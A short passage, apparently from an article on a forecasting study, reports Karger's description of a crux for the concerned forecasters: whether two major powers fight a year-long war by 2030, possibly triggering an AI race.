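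Karger also mentioned a crux that mattered mainly to the concerned group, which was whether two major powers would declare war on each other by 2030 and fight for at least a year. Such a war might set off a race to build more powerful AI. If neither event has happened by 2030, the concerned participants should become less worried, by their own forecasts.
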